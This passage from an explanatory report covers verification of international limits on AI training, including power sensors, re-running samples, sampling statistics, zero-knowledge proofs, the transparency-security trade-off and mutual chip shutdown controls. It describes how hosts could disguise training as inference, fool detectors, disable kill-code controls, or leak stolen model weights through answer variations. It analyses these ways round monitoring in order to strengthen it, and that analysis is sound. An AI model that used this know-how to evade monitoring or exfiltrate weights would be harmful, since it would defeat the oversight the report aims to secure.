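Sensors work best when training and inference are clearly different, and that difference is shrinking. Before a model answers, it reads the prompt. Reading keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, much as training does, whereas memory speed limits how quickly the chip can write the answer. Users who give a model whole books or code libraries therefore create a lot of inference that resembles training.

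Kimpson showed how this can mislead a detector by applying two published versions of the Gargiulo and Kulp classifier to his own recordings. The version trained to catch disguises found all three hidden runs, in which training and inference shared the chip, but classified all prompt reading as training. The other version misclassified only 2.4% of prompt reading but completely missed one of the hidden runs.

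Reinforcement learning causes the opposite problem, because it is training that can look like inference. If 90% of the computing in a run goes into the model's attempts at tasks, sensors will detect inference 90% of the time. Limits on the links between groups of chips also become less effective, because separate groups can make the attempts and exchange mainly text, with only occasional updates to the weights. Methods that change only a small part of a model make those updates shorter and harder to detect.

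An agreement should therefore count practice attempts towards the size of a training run, so that a company can't reduce the total by calling them inference. The company could still claim that it was serving customers. A network recorder would help to check this claim, since answers to customers leave the building and practice attempts don't. But this evidence is ambiguous too, because many models write long passages of reasoning that customers never see, and a company's own AI agents may work entirely inside the site.

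*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* focused on the initial training of large models, but warned that agreements might later need to cover inference and further training. Reinforcement learning is now a common method, so negotiators should plan to cover both from the start.

### Re-running samples in a shared data centre

If inspectors can't tell from outside what a chip did, they can have another computer repeat some of its work. In the scheme from the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, the jointly verified data centre does this with work that hardware at each site has recorded. Cankaya and colleagues developed the recording stage in more detail. With their recorder, one answer from the American company would go through the scheme as follows:

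1. A customer's question enters the data centre and the model's answer leaves. The recorder sends hashes of both to the Chinese inspectors, and both sides note the time.
2. The company stores the question, the answer and everything needed to repeat the work, including the model weights, the software version, the random numbers that helped choose the words, and details of other requests the chips handled at the same time.
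3. Later, the inspectors choose this answer at random. The company could not have known that they would.
4. The company sends the stored files to the shared data centre, which hashes the question and answer again. If the hashes differ from the recorded ones, the company has changed or lost the records.
5. The shared data centre runs the declared model on the question with the same settings.
6. It compares the new answer with the recorded one and gives the inspectors the result, without showing them the model or the customer's data.

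A match is strong evidence that the declared model produced the answer, but it doesn't prove that the company's chips did nothing else in the meantime. To check for other work, inspectors have to estimate how much computing the declared work needed and compare it with how much the chips could have done in that time.

The comparison in the last step is difficult because the same calculation can give slightly different results. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last few digits, and two chips may split up the same sum differently. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and every later word may then change as well.

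Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, measured these harmless differences in models with 3 to 30 billion weights to help catch a hacked server hiding stolen model weights in its answers. They found that strong protection would add very little cost. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, studied patient attackers who stay within the normal variation. Their method, tested on four models, adds up weak evidence from many answers and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. This limit holds only if normal traffic keeps behaving as it did during calibration.

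Even a small tolerance matters at a large site. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 chips, all producing answers, could leak about 40 megabits per second through differences small enough to pass a re-run check, which is enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, but it means recording and re-running would not reliably keep the results of a hidden run inside the building.

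The best remedy is to make the results exactly repeatable. Operators can already do this for inference if they use the same type of chip, the same software and the same grouping of requests. In April 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software that makes answers repeatable even when the grouping changes, reportedly with little loss of speed.

Training runs need a different kind of sample. The company could save the weights at intervals, and the shared data centre could repeat the work between two saved versions. At the same efficiency, 500 similar chips would take about 100 hours to repeat one hour of training on 50,000 chips. The different arrangement of chips could also change how results are rounded. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved the problem of recognising code and data that a host has designed to fool a partial re-run.

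The shared data centre may be the hardest part to agree on, because the host has to send its model there and both governments have to trust the machines. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), rules on data centre computing were not yet verifiable, but would be after five years of serious effort.

### How many samples to check

Inspectors don't need to re-run much of the work. If a share *f* of the recorded work is forbidden and they check *n* random samples:

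chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a fraction *f* of the recorded work is forbidden, each sample misses it with probability 1 − *f*, and the inspectors find nothing only if all *n* samples miss it. The total amount of recorded work therefore doesn't affect their chance of finding some. If 1% of the work is forbidden, 300 samples have about a 95% chance of including some of it. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% is forbidden, 3,200 samples have a 96% chance.

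A large violation at one site is therefore easy to find if it is in the records. In the running example, a second run above the threshold would take at least 23% of the site's chip-hours in 100 days, and a dozen samples would have a 96% chance of including part of it. But if inspectors sampled across a whole country, the same run would be much harder to find. If China had 12 million H100-equivalents, the run would take about 0.026% of the country's chip-hours in a year, and inspectors would need roughly 11,000 samples for a 95% chance of including part of it.

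These figures assume that every sample represents the same amount of computing. If an operator files a million short answers and one long training run as separate records, inspectors who choose records at random will almost certainly miss the training run. They should instead choose chip-hours at random and ask what each chip was doing then.

The formula also assumes that inspectors always recognise forbidden work when they sample it. If they recognise it only half the time and 1% of the work is forbidden, 300 samples give a 78% chance of detection instead of 95%. Harmless mismatches can also cause false alarms, about three in 300 checks if 1% of honest samples fail the comparison.

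The host must not be able to predict which records inspectors will sample, or change a record after they have chosen it. It also must not be able to avoid a check by saying the files are lost, so the agreement should count missing records as failed checks once they exceed a small allowance for genuine faults. Sampling also can't find work that nobody recorded.

### Whether six layers give six chances

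Baker and colleagues propose combining methods into six "largely independent" layers, three technical and three that rely on people. They argue that each complete layer could verify compliance by itself, so the others would still work if one failed.

| Layer | Evidence it provides | What could make it fail together with others |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what the chips ran | A hidden flaw in the chips, which could also affect the shared data centre |
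| Network recorders | Data that the host cannot change later | A flaw in the shared data centre that analyses the data, or an unknown connection out of the building |
| Power and other sensors | An estimate of how much the chips did | The same flaw in the shared data centre, or false information about the chips' speed |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | A small, loyal team, or a government that frightens its staff |
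| Interviews | Contradictions between accounts | The same team or government |
| Intelligence agencies | Intercepted messages, human sources and other secret information | Good secrecy, which also keeps evidence from other staff |

The technical layers depend on one another more than the word "independent" suggests. The clearest evidence comes from Kimpson and colleagues, including Baker, who found that re-running declared work makes a power meter much more informative only if inspectors know how fast the chip was running. A trustworthy report from the chip could tell them, but then the sensor layer would depend on the chip layer. An antenna beside the rack might measure the speed without creating that dependence, but nobody has yet developed this into a working check.

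The technical and human layers are more independent of each other. An engineer can still report a secret run if a chip is flawed, and a recorder can still work if the engineers stay loyal to their government. But, as with the search for undeclared sites, a careful government will try to defeat both layers.

The system is much more reliable if its layers fail independently. Suppose each of the six layers has a 30% chance of missing a violation. If their failures were independent, the chance that all six would miss it would be 0.07%. If the three technical layers always failed together, and so did the three human ones, the chance would be 9%, more than 100 times higher.

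The real figure is probably somewhere in between, and current tests can't show where. Baker and colleagues accept that hosts will probably be able to get around the technical layers until research advances substantially, and they call for pilot projects and teams that try to defeat the equipment. Each of the 2026 sensor tests attacked a single detector. A team that tried to defeat the recorder, the sensors and the re-runs at the same site would give much better evidence of whether one layer still works when another fails.

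## Limiting what inspections give away

The Chinese inspectors in the earlier examples would see more than they need to check compliance with the ban. They would walk past an American company's racks, collect its power readings and have its model re-run in a shared data centre. American inspectors in China would do the same. Each government has to decide how much it can safely show its rival, which may be less than the rival needs to see.

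### Why no level of inspection may work

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the *transparency–security trade-off*. They model it mathematically with two states, one of which may secretly arm while the other monitors it. Both would save money by agreeing on a limit. The monitoring state can use part of its saving to reward the other for complying, and stop if it catches the other cheating.

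The arming state will keep the deal only if it has a high enough chance of being caught cheating. That chance has to be higher if cheating would succeed quickly or bring a large advantage. If satellites and spies are good enough to catch cheating, the two states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, with no inspections. Otherwise the arming state has to let monitors in.

What monitors learn while checking compliance could also help their government win a war or an arms race. If they learn enough, their government does better by breaking the deal and using the information, and it cannot credibly promise not to. The inspected state therefore considers openness safe only up to a limit. A deal is possible only if that limit is at least as high as the minimum openness needed to deter cheating.

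Suppose the United States would sign only if it had an 80% chance of catching a forbidden Chinese run in time, and this took 12 visits a year. Suppose also that 8 visits would teach American planners enough about power and cooling to disable the sites in a surprise attack. Then no number of visits would suit both sides. If covering the cooling plant meant that planners needed 20 visits to learn enough, both sides could accept anything from 12 to 19.

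Without the trade-off between transparency and security, states in Coe and Vaynman's model always reach a deal, however tempting it is to cheat, because the arming state could admit enough inspectors to make detection certain. This assumes that enough access always reveals cheating, which is doubtful for AI because a chip keeps no trace of what it computed. The model also leaves out false alarms, and Coe and Vaynman accept that frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain.

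### Iraq, Britain and the superpowers

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but anyone who searched them would also learn how Saddam's guards protected him. The Special Security Office both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam.

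Saddam had reason to worry about inspections, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it still had weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off. That is hard to establish, because Washington was also trying to overthrow Saddam, but tapes of his meetings do show that Iraqi officials discussed whether an inspection would endanger the regime.

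Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, so spies and newspapers could keep track of it. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military work, so limits on air forces needed inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly to hide its weakness. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Britain particularly wanted to keep this from France, which it had promised to defend against a German attack.

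In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for the INF Treaty, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The two sides agreed after American negotiators narrowed the access they wanted. Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals' secrecy was protecting waste and incompetence more than military strength. Leaders can therefore change their estimates of the harm from revealing information, even when the inspectors' equipment stays the same.

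The arms races in these three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of it. Domestic politics matters too. Vaynman argues in her later book that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can help rivals reach agreement, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

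### Technologies with both civilian and military uses

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to examine the technology closely to tell them apart. If armies and industries also use it for many purposes, a close inspection exposes many things the agreement doesn't cover.

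| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Best prospects for a deal, as with long-range missiles from the 1970s | Modest prospects, as with warships and aircraft. States rely on intelligence or strictly limited visits. |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Modest prospects, as with nuclear technology. States accept intrusive inspections because these expose little else. | A "dead zone" where deals almost always fail, as with drones, cyber weapons and, later in the Cold War, anti-satellite weapons |

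Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 weapon technologies, and the results largely fitted it. But they classified the technologies themselves, and only two ever belonged in the most favourable group.

Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the superpowers' success in limiting long-range missiles in 1972, after they had failed to agree on a freeze in 1964. Vaynman and Volpe argue that missiles had also become easier to distinguish from space rockets, because the military kept them in underground silos while civilian rockets stood above ground at launch centres. If this is right, governments can make AI easier to inspect by arranging facilities differently, for example by putting training and inference in separate buildings.

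AI chips are not among the 24 technologies, because Vaynman and Volpe excluded components such as microprocessors. They would put most of what they excluded in the dead zone. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) is less pessimistic about large training clusters, placing them between missile silos and biotechnology because outsiders can see the clusters but the same chips may do both commercial and military work.

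Governments could exempt the most sensitive sites. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but, according to Coe and Vaynman, not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They defend the exemption, arguing that Iran might have refused a stricter deal. Exempting military data centres from an AI agreement would leave a more serious gap, because an army could do an entire forbidden training run in one of them.

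### What an AI inspection could reveal

The last column of this table is a judgement based on the two countries' positions in 2026, when American models were ahead and China had far fewer chips.

| What inspectors could learn | How they might learn it | Who would probably lose more |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | By stealing the copy that the host provides for re-running | The United States, because a thief gets a leading model without paying to train it |
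| Training methods | From code, logs and the length of each stage of training | Usually the United States, but a Chinese laboratory that had learned to train with fewer chips would lose a rare advantage |
| Experiment schedules | From the dates and sizes of runs, or from power readings | Whichever country is closer to an important new model |
| Military and intelligence work | From customer records, or by noticing which rooms are off limits | Whichever government rents more of its computing from commercial companies |
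| Bottlenecks | From idle chips, breakdowns and stocks of spare parts | China, because Washington could aim its export controls at the shortage |
| Targets for an attack | From the position of substations, cooling plant and cables | China, because more information about American sites is already public |

A weaker country may value secrecy most. Coe and Vaynman reason that a government will reveal any strength that helps it, with or without inspections, so its secrets are more likely to be weaknesses, like Britain's empty stores. If American inspectors found a third of the chips at a Chinese site idle for lack of spare parts, Washington would know which exports to restrict. It would also know it had less to fear from a race, and might lose interest in the agreement.

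A weaker country can still want limits, because it gains from slowing the leader. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, an article from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favours AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. China's intentions are hard to establish from outside, but it could reasonably want the limits and refuse the inspections that would let the United States rely on them.

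### Managed access and jointly built devices

Managed access works best for hiding things an inspector would otherwise see, such as wiring that the host can put behind a screen. It works less well against what inspectors piece together over many visits. Its success also depends on who the inspectors are. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral third party that reports only whether a state is complying. This works only if both sides trust the third party, and the inspection teams in Iraq were infiltrated even though they were supposed to be international.

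Some draft rules limit who may read the inspectors' findings. *Article IX*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, would have inspectors keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible when they report to the treaty's council. Scher and colleagues' proposal for training code and data is less protective, because it would pass everything to both governments. But even under *Article IX*, the inspectors would see the secrets, and the host would have to trust them to keep quiet.

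Industry may insist on stronger protection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that American drug companies lobbied against the proposed biological weapons inspections. It recommends inspecting only the largest clusters of chips. That would spare most companies, but inspectors would miss a forbidden run if a developer split it among smaller sites.

A device can replace some of the inspectors, but whoever builds it could add a hidden function. If the two countries build it together, each can examine the design, though neither can easily rule out tampering inside a modern chip. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, avoids this problem by having both sides bring their own computers to re-run samples of the host's work. They then compare the results and release them in a controlled form. A false result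 from the Chinese computer would be detected because it would not match the American computer's result.

This removes the need for a jointly trusted chip but creates another risk, because the Chinese computer has to hold all or part of an American model while checking it. The design therefore relies on physical monitoring and tight control of everything that leaves the room. The host would also need to keep or destroy the Chinese computer's memory afterwards.

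### Yes-or-no answers

The equipment could also be limited to *one-bit answers*, meaning a single yes or no. It would report only that a run took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, for example, and not that it took 7.3 × 10²⁵. Chinese inspectors would learn whether the run complied with the ban and very little else about it.

Giving inspectors only yes-or-no answers offers no protection if they can choose their own questions. If they know that a run took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, they could ask whether it was above the midpoint, then above the midpoint of the remaining half, and so on. Ten answers would give them the size to within about 10²³ operations. The agreement should therefore fix the questions beforehand.

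Even fixed questions reveal a pattern over time. If a device reported every day whether a site was training a model, a year of answers would show when each large run began and ended. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a theoretical study of AI systems that question each other, similarly found that accurate transcripts could add up to a substantial disclosure, and that breaking off the exchange could also give information away. It suggests measures such as shorter exchanges and less precise reports, but warns that each could also make the answers less reliable and so would need separate analysis.

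A one-bit answer is least useful when it reports a violation. If a device reported nothing else, the American company could blame a fault, and the Chinese government would have no evidence to show anyone. The agreement needs a procedure for revealing more in such cases, and it should be strict enough that neither side can use false suspicions to collect secrets.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose an official has two closed bags of 30 marbles each. She wants to prove to an inspector that both bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number.

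1. Out of the inspector's sight, she puts 70 marbles into each of two jars.
2. The inspector tosses a coin to decide which bag she must empty into which jar.
3. He counts the marbles in the jars and finds 100 in each.

The inspector already knew that an honest test would give 100, so he learns from the count only that the bags match. If one bag held only 25 marbles, the official could try to hide this by putting 75 in one of the jars. But the coin toss would send the bags to the wrong jars half the time, and the inspector would then count 105 and 95. If they repeated the test ten times, her chance of escaping detection would be about one in a thousand.

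In 2014 Alexander Glaser and colleagues proposed a similar test for nuclear warheads, using neutrons instead of marbles. They calculated that it could detect missing material while "revealing zero information", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*. In *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) describe an imaging system that accepted a matching object and rejected a non-matching one. The idea therefore works on real equipment, though their demonstration was not a treaty inspection.

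Computers can do the same with numbers. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) designed a system that would let a country prove that its secret list of warheads obeys a treaty's limits. In an AI version, the American company could record the size of every job and send the Chinese inspectors a hash of each entry. The company would have to add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, because otherwise the inspectors could hash every plausible size until one matched. It could then prove that no undeclared job in the records exceeded 10²⁶ operations, without showing any of the entries.

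The proof would show only that the records are consistent with the ban, and the records could be false. The inspectors would still have to count the chips and check what the chips had been used for. Most of the leaks in the table occur during these two steps.

The company could go further and prove that its chips carried out a particular computation, but this generally takes far more computing than the original work, and most existing methods hide a model's weights but not its structure. Ideally, inspectors could also check the proof much faster than they could repeat the work. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites mathematical limits on such fast checks when part of the computation is a black box, even if nothing needs to stay secret. The *System Overview* therefore relies on re-running and cross-checking for now, and would switch to zero-knowledge proofs if they became practical.

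### Stored data and better analysis

Data that looks harmless today may be revealing later. Daley argues that a government has to consider what a rival could use future AI systems to infer from stored records. An analyst in 2032 might be able to work out from 2027 power readings how a laboratory organised its training.

An agreement could require inspectors to delete such data, but the host could not confirm that they had kept no copy. It is safer to leave the data with the host and give inspectors only hashes, as the network recorder does. The host fears that inspectors would search all the old data freely. With only hashes they could not do that, but they could still ask for particular old records if they later learned of a new way to disguise training.

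Daley wants the whole system to meet a standard he calls *filterability*. The equipment and the rules should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, so that a host doesn't have to rely only on inspectors' promises to ignore its secrets. The host should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Daley also wants tests of how much information leaks when inspectors ask repeated questions or combine the answers with what they know from other sources.

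Daley cites a study of minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks. He acknowledges the results don't show that a whole inspection system would hold up against a government with spies, satellites and years of data. He considers it an open question whether AI monitoring can meet his standard against such an opponent.

Better analysis makes it harder to limit what inspections give away, because the methods that detect a hidden run can also extract secrets from permitted work. Even a short compliance report might show how fast a country could expand its computing when combined with satellite pictures, job advertisements and data on chip deliveries. Daley expects a vicious circle in which the host restricts access because it fears such inferences, its rival becomes less certain and demands more access, and the host grows more afraid. Better monitoring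 could then make an agreement less likely.

Coe and Vaynman are more hopeful about new technology because better satellites can reveal cheating without inspections, and they expose the same things about a country whether or not it signs an agreement. By their reasoning, better analysis helps when applied to pictures a government cannot stop others from taking. Daley, by contrast, is concerned about data that the host hands over but could have refused. Investment in analysing satellite pictures should therefore do less to discourage an agreement than investment in analysing inspectors' reports.

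### Publishing the research instead

Plan A would reduce the number of secrets by publishing almost all AI research. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan's main methods include making laboratories more transparent, slowing research, and spreading power among more companies and countries.

Under a proposal called *total research transparency*, anyone could read the code, methods and experimental results of the leading laboratories. Members of the public could also buy computing time in the research data centres to run their own experiments. Model weights and some training data would stay secret, even from the companies' own researchers. To make the weights harder to steal, the research data centres would be limited to sending out about one megabyte per second, all of it copied to a public database. Sending out a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days, even using the entire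 connection.

Plan A recommends publishing training methods and logs mainly to improve decisions. Officials who want to know whether a training method is dangerous now depend heavily on the company that developed it. If the method were public, academics and rival companies could point out mistakes. Publication would also make it harder to secretly train a model to be loyal to a company or government, and a company would have less reason to race for a better method if its competitors could read about it immediately. It would also help verification, because many outsiders could search the logs for violations and a cheat could not predict what they would look for.

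One objection to publishing methods is that it would help criminals and secret military projects. If the computing needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds a year, a hidden project that copied a year's published progress would need only a third as many chips, and so would be easier to hide. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) takes the opposite approach to Plan A by listing stopping the spread of algorithms and data among the measures that would increase confidence in compliance.

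Plan A replies that many methods would leak anyway, because researchers can remember them. It estimates that about 67% of progress in algorithms would leak under full publication. The figure would be about 47% if researchers worked inside a guarded site and only approved reports came out, and about 14% if the researchers also could not leave or communicate with anyone outside. Plan A calls these estimates very rough and says that they were not made by security experts. If the figures are about right, publication would add much less leakage than it first appears to, unless governments were prepared to confine researchers.

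They would also limit the development of new algorithms so that there would be less to leak. But governments would have to regulate research, and a promise to do that is the hardest of the five to verify. Publication would help governments check research at declared sites but would not reveal research at hidden ones.

The other main objection is that the United States would give away part of its lead, and its companies some of their most valuable property. Plan A expects leading companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose the idea for this reason. It answers that China would have to publish too, and that American and Chinese auditors would both check the logs. This exchange is fair for the world as a whole if it prevents a dangerous race, but it is harder to justify to a company whose competitors have fewer good ideas to publish. Plan A also acknowledges that companies might avoid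 safety tests that could embarrass them if they could not keep the results private, so regulators would have to make some tests compulsory.

Publishing would remove only some of the harm from exposure. A rival could no longer gain much by stealing training methods or experiment schedules, but model weights, military work, shortages and site layouts would still need the protections described above. How much to publish also depends on what the two governments promise. To verify a ban on undeclared training runs, they need to know where each run took place and how large it was, but the methods can stay secret. If they agree on a capability ceiling, as in Plan A, they also need to see new methods to judge which are too dangerous.

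## Giving each side the power to stop the other's computing

Suppose Chinese inspectors confirm that an American company has started an undeclared run that will pass 10²⁶ operations in three weeks. China can protest, restrict exports or start a large run of its own, but none of these will stop the American run in time if Washington is determined to let it continue. American accusations that Russia was violating the INF Treaty had equally little effect.

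Some designers want each side to be able to stop the other's computing. The idea comes from nuclear arms control, where the United States and the Soviet Union once agreed to stay vulnerable to each other.

### The ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 let the United States and the Soviet Union each defend only two areas against long-range missiles, the capital and one field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area each. Neither country could defend its whole territory, so most of its people remained exposed to attack.

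The two governments accepted this because each relied on being able to hit back after a nuclear attack. A country with a good defence might hope to strike first, destroy most of its rival's missiles on the ground and intercept the rest. The rival would build more missiles to prevent that. Suppose Soviet planners wanted 200 warheads to reach their targets after an American first strike, and each American interceptor could stop one warhead. They would need 300 surviving warheads against 100 interceptors, but 2,200 against 2,000. A limit on interceptors therefore made it easier to accept a limit on missiles. On the day they signed the ABM Treaty, the two governments also signed an interim agreement that froze their numbers of missile launchers.

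Cheating on the treaty was slow and visible, because a nationwide defence needed huge radars that took years to build. In 1983 American satellites spotted one near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar.

Critics thought it was wrong to leave citizens undefended on purpose. The strategist Donald Brennan popularised the abbreviation MAD, for "mutual assured destruction", to ridicule the policy, and President Ronald Reagan wanted to replace it with a missile shield. The treaty also failed to stop the arms race. Both countries put several warheads on each missile, so their warhead totals kept rising while the number of launchers stayed frozen. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the treaty in 2002 because he wanted defences against smaller states such as North Korea.

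In 1972 both countries were already vulnerable because neither knew how to build a nationwide defence that worked, so they were giving up something they didn't have. An AI agreement that creates a new vulnerability requires a much bigger sacrifice.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang described *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), a proposal that assumes AI projects are already vulnerable to sabotage. They expect a state that sees a rival trying to gain dominance through AI to sabotage the rival's project before it succeeds. If the rival expects this too, it has little reason to try.

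AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that under MAIM a government threatens to act first, on its own judgement of what the rival is about to achieve, whereas under nuclear deterrence (MAD) it threatens to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors think MAIM will arise naturally, but that governments need to maintain it. They recommend better communication and verification, credible means of sabotage, and data centres in rural areas, where an attack would not kill civilians.

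MAIM doesn't need a treaty, which is an advantage while the official talks produce so little. But without one, the two governments have not agreed which projects would justify sabotage. They could define an undeclared run above 10²⁶ operations as a violation beforehand, but to identify a "bid for dominance" they would have to guess each other's intentions.

### Plan A's shutdown controls

In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the two governments deliberately create this mutual vulnerability, which is called "mutually assured compute destruction". They do so because Plan A slows the development of algorithms but lets countries keep adding chips, so if the deal collapsed, they could race with far more computing than they had when they signed.

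In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson works out how much faster that race could be. He is concerned about an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and progress speeds up. Plan A estimates that ten times as much computing makes this about five times faster. A hundred times as much would therefore make it about 25 times faster (5 × 5). The table applies this estimate to an explosion that would have taken a year with the computing available in 2030.

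| Year the deal collapses | Computing compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | One year |
| 2033 | About 100 times | 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times | About 600 times | Less than a day |

These figures depend on a rough estimate of how computing affects research, applied far beyond anything researchers have observed. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, gives a milder example, supposing that a country one year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033. Either figure would leave other governments very little time to respond.

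Plan A would therefore let each side eliminate the computing that the other had added since the deal began. Kokotajlo describes two ways to do this and would use both.

The technical way is to design new chips that need a regular code from the rival government. American chips would run only while China kept sending codes, and vice versa. Either government could then stop the other's chips by withholding codes, without a military attack. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* concedes that this technology may not be ready in time, and suggests cruder kill switches until it is. Like attestation, the control would also have to resist tampering by a government that can take its own chips apart.

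The physical way to do this is to build new data centres in third countries, within the rival's reach. Kokotajlo's example is American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country could seize the other's data centres. He thinks such seizures would be less likely to start a world war than Chinese missiles landing in Northern Virginia, where many American data centres are now.

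The host countries would have to agree, and they would risk two foreign armies fighting over the data centres on their soil. Kokotajlo expects some countries to volunteer in return for money, a share in the data centres and some power over how AI develops. He says the sites need not be in Canada or Mongolia. Finding enough electricity could be as hard as getting consent. Mongolia's power stations have a total capacity of around 2 gigawatts, while a single campus planned for Abu Dhabi would need 5 gigawatts.

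### If one side withdraws

A withdrawal is not far-fetched. *Introducing Plan A* cites the Iran nuclear deal, which the United States left little more than two years after it took effect. Suppose a new American president decides in 2033 that superintelligence is safe to build and leaves the AI deal. From Kokotajlo's account, events might go like this:

1. An American company starts training above the agreed ceiling. The public logs show the run, or they stop updating, which is itself a warning.
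2. China demands that the run stop and threatens tariffs or other penalties. Most disputes should end here.
3. If the run continues and Chinese leaders consider it an extreme danger, they stop sending codes. The new American chips shut down when the last code expires.
4. The United States stops sending codes to the new Chinese chips.
5. If someone has disabled the control and the American chips keep running, Chinese troops move in on the data centres in Mongolia. Kokotajlo expects the staff to destroy the chips before the troops can take them. American troops do the same in Canada.
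6. Both countries are left with roughly the computing they had before the deal, and can race again from there.

The third step could take an hour or a month, depending on how long each code lasts. If codes last a month, the company may finish its run before they expire. If they last an hour, a broken cable could shut down a large part of the American economy. Negotiators would have to choose a duration in between and provide several routes for delivering the codes.

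The last step would not restore the situation in 2029. Researchers would still know the better algorithms, and Forethought points out that Plan A publishes even the methods it bans, so a country that left the agreement could start using them immediately. Chip factories could also replace the lost chips. Plan A therefore confines factories and robots to special zones that the rival can also destroy. By the late 2030s, according to Davidson, carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

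### Unclear violations and the temptation to strike first

Nuclear deterrence benefits from a clear signal, because radar can detect missiles in flight. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares AI to a situation where governments could learn of a missile launch only from a panel of experts who often disagree.

AI Frontiers describes two mistakes American analysts might make. They might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud service. Or they might miss a better algorithm that lets China advance without many new chips. Something similar to the second mistake happened in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that surprised senior American officials because it had needed much less computing than comparable American models.

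Kokotajlo replies that Plan A's public research logs make violations much easier to see. This is convincing for a large run at a declared site, but less so for research whose danger is a matter of opinion, and Kokotajlo says his greatest worry is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake. A shutdown threat therefore works better for enforcing a ban with a numerical threshold than for enforcing a promise not to do anything reckless.

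Uncertainty can also lead a government to strike first. Under MAIM, according to AI Frontiers, each side knows it may be attacked if it looks close to a breakthrough, so each has a reason to attack before the other does. Spying adds to the danger, because a government that catches foreign agents in its laboratories can't easily tell whether they came to monitor progress, steal research or prepare for sabotage. AI Frontiers still calls MAIM a useful starting point, and argues that better indicators and clear thresholds for action would help.

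Plan A reduces the temptation to strike first if both shutdown controls work. Each government, not its data centres, would issue the codes, so China could still switch off American chips after losing its own. A first strike would therefore gain the United States little, as it would against a country that keeps nuclear missiles on submarines.

That changes if one side secretly disables the control in its own chips. Davidson expects a cheating government to do this, and to prepare to defend its own data centres and destroy the other side's. He suggests barring each country's forces from the area around the data centres it owns abroad. Inspectors would also have to test the controls regularly by withholding the code from chips they pick at random and checking that those chips stop.

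### Unequal losses and empty threats

A threat to shut down the other side's computing might fail because nobody believes it. Davidson considers this the most serious problem with Plan A. Fear of retaliation keeps governments from attacking under MAD, which is the result everyone wants, but under Plan A it keeps them from shutting down a cheat's computing, so the cheating succeeds.

The choice can be put as a rough rule. A government should use the control only if:

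chance of disaster × chance that a shutdown prevents it × harm of the disaster > harm of the shutdown

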